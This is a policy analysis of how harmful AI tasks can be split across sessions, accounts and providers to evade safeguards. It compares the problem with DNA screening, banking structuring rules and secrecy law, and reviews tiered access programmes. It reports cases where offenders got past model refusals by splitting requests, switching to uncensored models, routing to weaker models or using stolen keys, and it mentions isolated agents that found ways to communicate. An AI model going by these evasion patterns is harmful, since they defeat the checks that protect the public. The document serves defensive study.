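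Pooling is difficult even inside one company. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes how privacy rules prevent separate services at a firm such as Microsoft from showing one another their users' prompts. Its system lets them share a disguised fingerprint of a suspicious prompt instead. The service that detects the prompt removes names and other personal details, converts the text into a list of numbers, and keeps only whether each number is positive, so 0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.9 becomes 1010. It then flips some of the digits at random, so that nobody can be sure of any of them, and sends the result to the other services, which look for close matches in their own records.

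More flipping increases privacy but makes matching less accurate. In a large test, the fingerprints matched related attacks correctly 79.2 per cent of the time, which is 93 per cent of the accuracy the researchers achieved without the privacy protection. That is a small loss, but Gill and colleagues designed the system for prompts that one service has already recognised as attacks. In a well-divided task no part looks like an attack, so no service would send a fingerprint. To detect such a task, the services would also have to exchange fingerprints of ordinary requests and look for parts that complement one another rather than match.

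Several companies would also have to share information across legal and commercial boundaries, telling competitors something about their customers. They would need a common way to recognise one customer under different accounts, and they would have to exchange the information within seconds to stop the last part. A single provider that serves all the parts can skip these steps and keep its customers' histories in one place, though it then holds a great deal of information about them.

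Existing proposals for sharing information between companies mostly cover known threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated organisation for AI companies, with anonymised incident reports and different levels of access for different members. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where frontier developers, data centre operators and government agencies would exchange warnings. It notes that the centre in the US government's AI Action Plan would serve critical industries that use AI but leave out the companies that develop it. Even the broader centre proposed in *AI Integrity* would circulate incident reports, attack techniques and early signs of coordinated campaigns. This could help companies recognise a returning attacker, as banks do when they exchange warnings about suspicious customers. It would not help if three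 companies had each answered one ordinary question, because none of them would have an incident to report.

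## What recorded cases of misuse show

AI companies and security firms publish some of the misuse they find. Their reports describe people with real aims and uneven skills, whom experiments can only imitate. Nearly all the cases involve a few general models rather than a market of narrow agents, so they are better evidence about decomposition and assembly than about how well a screened network would work.

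### Who gets into the records

Some of the evidence comes from offenders' own machines. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) draws on prompt logs and other files that AI coding tools left there. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers mostly used closed models, whose developers don't publish the parameters, and exposed these files online by accident. The collection therefore probably overrepresents careless hackers, but it also includes campaigns in which the models hardly ever refused, which a provider's own records might miss.

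Most of the other evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify, which leaves out anyone who did little or hid it well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes the cases the company found most notable, not typical ones. Anthropic has an interest in appearing to catch offenders, though it admits several failures of its safeguards.

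People who spread ordinary tasks over several companies are probably missing from all these reports. They matter most to the argument about splitting, but the published cases can't show how common they are.

### Dividing the work

Talos found that offenders split risky work across sessions and files, and that this was an effective way to get past the models' safeguards. Many offenders didn't need to, since an unverified claim to have permission was often enough. It is therefore hard to tell from the logs how much an offender gained by dividing a task.

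The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins from start to finish without human supervision. Its operators gave more than a dozen agents different roles, and no agent had the whole objective. They compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected.

Hephaestus is a small agent network. Its narrow roles helped the attackers because the safeguards checked each request separately. The attackers also ran the hand-overs between agents, so no one else could put a gateway there.

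Anthropic describes an Iranian developer of surveillance malware who used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations and asked for pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less effective when the developer split the work across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no success rate for those pieces, so readers can't work out how much of the refused help the developer later obtained.

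In another case, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It also split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

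The failed test is some evidence that assembly is harder outside a computer. But the engineers already had hardware and expertise, and the same model that wrote the software could help them diagnose the failure. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. By the time it banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

### Moving to a more permissive model

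Some offenders switched models when one refused. Talos describes one who spent a long time trying to get a model to look for weaknesses in other people's apps, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. The resulting agent broke into at least one app and copied a database of more than 1,300 users. Laboratory studies had already found that attackers gain from combining models with different safeguards. This offender replaced the first model for the part it wouldn't do, which takes less planning than dividing a task.

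Anthropic found a commercial version of the same idea in May 2026. A reseller ran a platform for dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the investigation led to the platform. Its developers had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic doesn't say that the researchers intended harm, and similar work can help with vaccines. But the case shows a risk in relying on routers to make a network of specialists valuable, because a router that can pick the best model for a job can also pick the least strict one.

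Of these recorded cases, a network of more than 20 dating apps most resembles a market of specialised agents. Its operator used several providers for separate jobs. Claude wrote the messages of over 4,700 invented people, another company's model suggested replies for hired humans, and an image model made the profile pictures. At least 25,000 real people talked to the invented ones in two weeks. Anthropic writes that neither the deception nor how the apps made money was visible in any single exchange.

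Anthropic still found the operation and shared what it knew with the other providers. However, the work was not split evenly, since Claude handled about 2.36 million messages over those two weeks. The company that supplied only the images would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

Refusals did sometimes leave people with less capable help. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. In a separate case, employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. They turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, both of which they thought had weaker safeguards. The bird flu researcher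 apparently had to settle for a far weaker assistant, but the Zhipu employees may not have lost much by switching if the other company's model was about as good as Fable.

All the cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos. This fits Anthropic's view that the safeguards on Fable and Mythos work. But Fable came out in June 2026, so the public had it for less than three of the nine months covered, and Mythos was never open to everyone. It's probably too early to conclude much from how rarely they appear. The cases also can't show what offenders could do with the strongest models.

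### How much skill it still takes

Talos concludes that an offender's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but they couldn't improve them. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model supplied a basic version before it began to object, and the novice then had to argue with it over each repair.

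A more capable offender built a platform for sending bulk email. They understood email well but had limited programming skill, and they often told the AI only what result they wanted. The platform sent messages, but its parts worked poorly together. An authentication check failed throughout the recorded period, the statistics contradicted one another, and the AI spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused. Another offender asked whether one AI could direct several others on different servers, but Talos found no evidence that this system ever ran.

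Guru and colleagues looked for what separates dangerous offenders from the rest. They matched the activity of each of the 832 accounts to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the offender's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

The number of different techniques an actor used was only weakly correlated with their risk score (r = 0.27), accounting for roughly 7 per cent of the variation. The number also differed little between skill levels, presumably because the model can now supply techniques that the user doesn't know. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled actors and about 20 for the most skilled.

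Guru and colleagues' main example is an espionage campaign by a state-sponsored group. Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it first detected the activity in mid-September 2025. The group set up Claude Code to run commands, steal credentials and decide what to do next, with people stepping in at only a few points. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. Yet it used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to how it chained the stages of the attack together.

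They also argue that orchestration now separates low-risk from high-risk actors in general, but the evidence for that is thinner. They rely heavily on this one campaign and don't measure orchestration across the 832 accounts, partly because the catalogue has no category for it. The best marker they did measure was whether someone used AI to move around inside a network after breaking in. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that gap comes from the way the score works, because it partly reflects how much the model contributed and how much harm was possible.

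Good orchestration seems to be getting less scarce, which weakens the argument that someone who collects all the parts of a split capability may still be unable to use them. In its September report, Anthropic says that the method it documented in November 2025 has spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that anyone can download software that does much of the same coordination. One French-speaking activist, working alone with a set of AI sub-agents, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic now thinks that intent distinguishes criminals from state groups better than sophistication does.

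This is hard to reconcile with Talos's emphasis on skill a month earlier. The difference is probably due partly to selection, since Anthropic wrote up its most striking cases, while Talos also described people whose projects barely worked. Both could also be right, if the software for coordinating agents is easy to get but using it well still takes judgement. Even in Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. It would be risky to design a network on the assumption that attackers can't coordinate agents, given how fast their ability to do so has changed within a year.

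### What a single provider could see

The espionage campaign involved 13 of the 14 broad stages and aims in the ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic could reconstruct so much of it because the group used Anthropic's model nearly throughout. If the group had bought each stage from a different specialist, each specialist would have had evidence of only its own stage.

Other cases show the same advantage. Anthropic says it often stops influence operations before they publish anything, because their operators use Claude to plan the campaign and choose targets as well as to write the material. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which all looked mundane, but also had it write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A provider that had handled only the price quotes would have had very little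 evidence of misuse.

These examples favour a single system over separate operators, but such cases are also more likely to be reported. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they are most likely to detect people who leave a lot of evidence in one place.

The recorded cases also don't show what would have happened under a different structure. A gateway with full records might have detected that the Hephaestus agents were working towards one goal, or the operators might have avoided the gateway and run an open-weight model. A gateway would also have to be the only route between agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated but found a way to communicate, so operators have to enforce separation rather than assume it.

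Offenders are also making it harder for any provider to tell who is using its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a group linked to China that used software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. People use such tools partly to share costs, but Google warns that they can also hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring. It doesn't estimate how much misuse providers miss as a result. It recommends that providers look for the network infrastructure behind these services.

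Pooling can also put many people's requests into one account. Anthropic found a single reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that kept a checklist for each account, as Isak and Dressman propose, would have combined what those customers obtained. It might have flagged the account for an attack that nobody was attempting, while missing a customer who also bought access through other resellers. Anthropic bans such resellers when it finds them, which avoids having to work out who sent what. But the operator of the platform for life-science researchers returned within days of its ban, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

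Stolen access is another problem. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill a customer's account. The activist's requests were mixed in with the real owners' requests. The central directory of owners that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have led investigators to the victims.

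## How gene synthesis, banking and secrecy rules handle split requests

Long before AI agents existed, DNA suppliers, banks and governments had to work out whether a series of ordinary-looking requests served one harmful aim. They have tried software, identity checks, criminal law and secrecy, and their experience gives some idea of how burdensome these measures are and where they fail.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

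A gene synthesis company makes DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as text. Researchers use the DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, but someone could also try to use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to the early 2000s, when a few companies began comparing orders with databases of dangerous sequences. If an order matches a regulated pathogen or toxin, an expert at the company looks into the customer and the intended use before accepting or refusing it. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had a common screening procedure since 2009. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, although his own company takes part in it.

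In published tests that split orders among several firms, most firms supplied parts of something they should have refused to supply whole. The consortium called the main study misleading, saying that its members had screened correctly and that the companies knew the orders came from prominent university laboratories. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, instead describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Whichever account is right, no firm could have learned from its own records what the others had shipped.

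In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed addressing this problem with a clearing house that would investigate suspicious matches, look for related orders at other suppliers and contact the police. Such network-level screening would have required competitors to share information about their customers. When US officials wrote voluntary guidance in 2010, they rejected even a common list of approved customers, partly because suppliers would have had to share their customer lists.

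Later US guidance, issued in 2023, recommended that suppliers consider whether several short orders could be joined into a dangerous sequence. A framework published in 2024 would have required suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers to use methods for detecting such orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, that requirement was due to start in October 2026, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework.

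Methods that consider context across orders are also still "nascent", according to Zakaria and colleagues. Software for recognising a single dangerous sequence has improved much faster. Epstein and colleagues report that after researchers updated screening tools in 2025 to cope with AI-designed sequences, the tools missed only 3 per cent of the malicious orders in a second test. Sun and colleagues found a similar imbalance in AI screeners.

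### DNA rules in late 2026

The White House issued a new policy on screening DNA synthesis orders on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders above a minimum length with government-tested software, and keep records for at least eight years. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the rules elsewhere.

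| | Who has to comply | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers who want to sell to them | Issued November 2026, fully in force October 2027 | Loss of federal funding, for up to five years |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, though the guidance addresses all users and providers | Published October 2024 | None for ignoring the guidance |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA there | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected 2027 | Up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue |

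The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* builds on binding law, including a 2001 act that regulates which sites may hold certain pathogens and toxins. But suppliers are not legally required to follow the guidance itself.

Under the US policy, screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so investigators could connect two suspicious orders placed with different companies. However, the tools wouldn't flag a part that looks harmless. The eight years of records might help police reconstruct what somebody bought, but probably only after other evidence had led them to that person.

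The rules' limited coverage is a more immediate weakness. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, but companies that don't screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery. NTI wants Congress to extend the US duties to every supplier and has pointed to bills in both chambers as a basis.

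*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) collects experts' reactions to the US policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to make misuse harder, but he thinks somebody could still spread purchases over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, but the many already in use won't have to. The older machines resemble open-weight models, since no supplier sees what their owners do with them.

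Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Such an estimate depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how many attackers screening would stop, and there is very little data on either. The funder Sentinel Bio has set goals that are easier to check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists them as more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening by 2030, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. With 700 suppliers, the first goal would still allow nearly 140 that don't screen. Sentinel Bio also wants attackers to be unsure enough about which suppliers are lax that they can't easily choose one.

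DNA orders should be easier to screen than requests to AI agents. Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous pathogens, so software can check whether an ordered fragment matches part of one. Most harmful AI tasks have no such reference, and a user can divide them in many ways. Fragments found only in a dangerous pathogen also have few legitimate buyers, so a supplier can refuse or investigate those orders without inconveniencing many customers. A DNA company also has to ship its product to an address, which gives it time to ask questions, while a model can answer within seconds.

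Even with these advantages, the industry has no well-established way to detect related orders at different companies. Its hundreds of independent suppliers are more like an open market of AI agents than a single provider. If one company made all the world's synthetic DNA, it could at least compare each order with the customer's earlier orders.

Zakaria and colleagues describe "Know Your Scientist", a proposal that borrows from banking and would put more weight on verifying the user than on inspecting each request. They also recommend legally protected channels through which suppliers could share anonymised data on rejected orders and attempts to evade the rules. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers across borders, although detecting distributed purchases often depends on such sharing.

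### Cash deposits and structuring

US banking law deals with splitting more directly. Under rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report to the Treasury any cash deposit or withdrawal of more than $10,000. It must add together deposits made on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. For example, if a bank knows that a customer deposited $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, it must report the $11,000 total.

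In 1986 Congress made it a crime, called structuring, to divide transactions in order to avoid a cash report. The law applies even if the money is honestly earned. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant was trying to avoid the report. Banks must tell the Treasury about suspected structuring even when the deposits are too small to require a cash report.

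All of this depends on verified identity. A bank has to check who its customers are when they open accounts, and for reportable cash transactions it must also record who brought the money and for whom. The system can fail badly when those details are wrong. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to breaking US laws against money laundering. According to the Justice Department, one criminal network moved more than $470 million through the bank, largely by depositing cash in accounts held in other people's names, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank held all the evidence and had a legal duty to add it up. A single AI provider could fail in the same way if it kept good histories but attached them to the wrong people.

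Linking deposits at different banks requires further powers. Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the Treasury can ask thousands of financial institutions whether they have dealt with a named suspect. Banks may also share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and the law protects them from lawsuits over it. Both methods require a suspicion, but banks send cash reports to one government database whether or not anything looks wrong, and investigators can search it later for deposits at different banks.

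The equivalent for AI would be to require every operator to report ordinary requests for sensitive parts to a central body. That would be far more intrusive than the centres people have proposed for sharing incident reports among AI companies, and it would produce a huge number of reports about innocent people, as the banking rules have. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year.

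The US Government Accountability Office found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5 per cent of the cash reports filed over roughly a decade. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, about 4 per cent of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The 19 banks spent $2.4 billion on compliance and employed more than 14,000 people to do it.

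Those last figures come from an industry that would like lighter rules, and a report can be useful even if nobody contacts the bank about it. The Government Accountability Office's earlier study, *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), estimated that over 72 per cent of investigators at six federal agencies had used the banks' reports. It also estimated that compliance cost the 11 banks it examined between 0.4 and 2.4 per cent of their operating expenses. So the reports help with investigations at a cost that banks can bear, but it is much less clear that they stop money laundering. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

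The law against structuring has also hurt innocent people. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authority had seized money for suspected structuring, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. A shop might make frequent small deposits because its insurance covers only a limited amount of cash. The authority had already promised in 2014 to stop most seizures of money from legal sources, and Congress restricted them in 2019.

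Banks have two advantages that AI providers lack. First, a bank can simply add deposits together, so $6,000 and $5,000 always make $11,000, whereas two answers from AI agents matter together only if they complement each other. Second, a bank can accept the deposit and file a report. An unnecessary report does the customer little harm, and the authorities may still be able to freeze the funds months later. An AI provider that answers a request and then waits for an investigation will already have supplied the last part of the capability.

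### Secrets made of unclassified parts

Governments have a similar problem with information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, US officials can classify a collection of individually unclassified items, a practice called classification by compilation. They can do this only if the collection reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the usual standard for classification. For example, a fuel delivery, a cancelled training course and a change to a medical appointment might each be unclassified, but a list of all three for one military unit could reveal when it will deploy.

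The rule binds officials who handle the compiled document but does little to stop outsiders from compiling published items themselves. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author said he had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

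Officials can try to prevent such compilation by withholding the parts. Under the "mosaic theory" in US secrecy law, an agency may refuse to release a harmless-looking item because an adversary could combine it with others. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold the identities of researchers and institutions that had worked on one of its programmes.

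Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepts the mosaic theory's premise that adversaries can combine harmless pieces of information, but objects that agencies have used the theory in ways nobody can disprove. Almost any fact could be useful in combination with others, and a judge can't easily show that no adversary has those others, so agencies could use the theory to withhold almost anything. Pozen found that they relied on it more aggressively after the September 2001 attacks, and he wanted judges to examine these claims more closely instead of deferring to the government.

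In 2002, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the government could close immigration hearings for people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. One accepted the argument that open hearings could give terrorists useful fragments of information, but the other rejected it, partly because it seemed to have no limit.

An AI provider could make the same mistake if it refused ordinary requests because they might be part of a barred task. A reasonable safeguard would be to require the screener to name the task, the other parts it needs, and the evidence that someone is collecting them. The checklists in Isak and Dressman's system come close to this, since experts have to define the components in advance. But this safeguard would not catch a combination that nobody has foreseen, which is what the mosaic theory is supposed to cover.

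There is very little evidence on how well either secrecy rule works, because nobody can count the times adversaries failed to piece together a secret. An AI provider would have more choice than an agency answering a public records request, because it can give an answer to a verified researcher and withhold it from a stranger. A document released to one member of the public is in effect available to everyone, so the agency gains little from knowing who asked.

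### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, divided knowledge among its workers. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that each person should know everything needed for their job and nothing else. Most workers learned what they had been making only when news of Hiroshima came out. People in narrow jobs therefore had much less to give away, deliberately or by accident.

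These compartments also slowed the work. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young technicians who ran calculations without knowing what they were for. They completed three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them the purpose. The group also changed its methods, but Feynman credited the technicians with inventing many of the improvements once they knew the aim. At the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, workers who hadn't been told enough about the material were storing it unsafely.

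Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let scientists discuss their work across divisions because designing the atomic bomb required many kinds of expertise. Some of the most damaging espionage came from there. Klaus Fuchs worked in the theoretical division and had previously worked on uranium enrichment, so he knew about several parts of the project. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed information to the Soviet Union. Fuchs and Hall didn't know about each other's spying, but Soviet scientists could compare their reports. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely based on the American design.

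The Soviet Union was in much the same position as a user who collects answers from several agents. It combined the parts outside the project, where the compartments had no effect. The people who could tell it most were those whose jobs required a broad view. An agent network would have a similar weak point in its orchestrator, because even if a designer keeps the other agents narrow, the orchestrator needs enough information to combine their work.

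The Soviet effort still took four years after the war's end, partly because making the nuclear material required an enormous industrial programme. A software task would face no comparable delay. The spies were also insiders with authorised access, whereas an AI service sells its answers to outsiders. The customer still knows the overall goal even if each agent doesn't, and in the Hephaestus break-ins the agents' ignorance helped the attackers.

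### Linkage and the non-proliferation analogy

Each of these safeguards depends on someone being able to connect the parts with the person or group collecting them. Sun and colleagues proved this for an idealised AI service, and banking comes closest to making that connection in practice. Banking has verified customers, a total that anyone can calculate, a central database and criminal penalties, but it still misses a great deal when criminals use other people's names.

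*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws its precedents from efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It compares advanced AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, and proposes that governments know where the chips are and stop them from being smuggled to terrorists and other rogue actors. It also proposes protecting the parameters of the most advanced models like other sensitive information, and compares preventing malicious use of AI services to screening DNA orders.

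Fissile material is well suited to control because it is scarce and inspectors can measure it. If someone removes a little at a time, inspectors will eventually find less in the plant than there should be, even if they don't know who took it. An AI service has no comparable stock to measure, because it can give the same answer to any number of people.

Governments can count chips, and restricting them may limit who can train or run the largest models. But it doesn't limit what people request from models that somebody else runs, so a person can collect parts A, B and C from three online services without any advanced chips. The comparison with DNA screening is the part of the analogy that applies to split requests, because DNA suppliers still struggle to connect orders placed with different companies.

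Hendrycks and colleagues treat screening as only partly a technical matter. They call training AI systems to refuse harmful requests a "tame" problem, one with clear boundaries and criteria for success. They call validating customer information and coordinating between countries "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and need continual adjustment. The experience of banks and DNA suppliers supports that distinction, and it favours a single provider, which has to verify only its own customers, over a market of independent agents.

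## Who is given access to powerful systems and to their parts

A provider that verifies its customers can also decide how much of its system each may use. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach, in which the developer keeps the AI system and lets people use it under conditions. The developer has to limit what people do with the system and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Both are easier when the model runs on the developer's servers than on users' own machines.

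Structured access doesn't require splitting anything, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now practise it with single models.

### One model behind two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's two versions of one model, are the best test of this. Fable's extra safeguards reduce performance very little for most users. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos. The gap was larger on a coding test of the previous versions, for which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8 per cent for Fable and 60.9 per cent for Mythos.

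The ability that Anthropic withholds seems to be real. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, and concluded that it was a major advance in exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. But the lead that Mythos models have over cheaper ones can be modest. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published flaws, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. Anthropic therefore has to restrict its Opus models too, and the same would apply to any narrow agent that ran on one.

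Anthropic also withholds some abilities from everyone. Help Net Security reports that during training the company limited the new models' gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. Performance on those skills stayed at about the level of Opus 5.5, and related coding skills didn't suffer. If somebody stole the model, this limit would remain at least until the thief retrained it, whereas separate classifiers would no longer protect it.

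Access restrictions have affected biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, though it knew many were harmless, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. After an August update, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, mostly because the update allowed everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

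Fable 5.2 blocked even less, with about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Correcting mistakes accounts for only part of the decline over the year, because Anthropic also began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which permitted some requests that had been restricted. The figures also cover all users together, so although the average user rarely meets a block, a virologist who wants help with virology may still find that Fable refuses nearly everything.

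### Who qualifies for fewer restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic made Mythos Preview available, at first only to a small group of chosen partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but the company expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need such tools. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing would have reached one in a thousand. In Help Net Security's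 *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organisations have it.

Access has since become much wider. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
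|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test systems, including writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Similar tests on critical infrastructure, and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

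An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also background-check staff, control the devices they use, and supply evidence such as a testing accreditation or a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Within six months, access to this class of model for defensive work went from about 50 chosen organisations to anyone who passes these checks.

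Access for biology has expanded more slowly. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, had only its first participants when Fable 5.1 came out in September. By November, organisations could apply to use Mythos for biomedical research.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals and organisations can apply for its Blue tier, which reduces refusals on some general models. The newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has the Red tier, which is for organisations. OpenAI also limits some models to approved customers. Anyone can use GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, but only Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version for security work, and GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. This is somewhat closer to splitting the capability,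 since the specialist model is a separate product, but OpenAI also reduces refusals on its general models for the same customers.

Both companies have tightened security on approved accounts, which makes sense because offenders often use stolen access. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a physical device since September 2026, after an identity check that includes a government ID. At least every seven days, Anthropic's Defense customers must replace the keys that let software use their accounts, so a thief can't use a stolen key for long.

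There is little evidence on how well the checks select people. In describing its programme, neither company states how many applicants it refused or how many approved users it later caught misusing a model. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

Verification can still improve screening, since Sun and colleagues found that providers can stop attacks with far fewer false blocks when legitimate users are recognisable. A provider that has identified security professionals can be strict with unknown users without obstructing most of the people who need restricted help.

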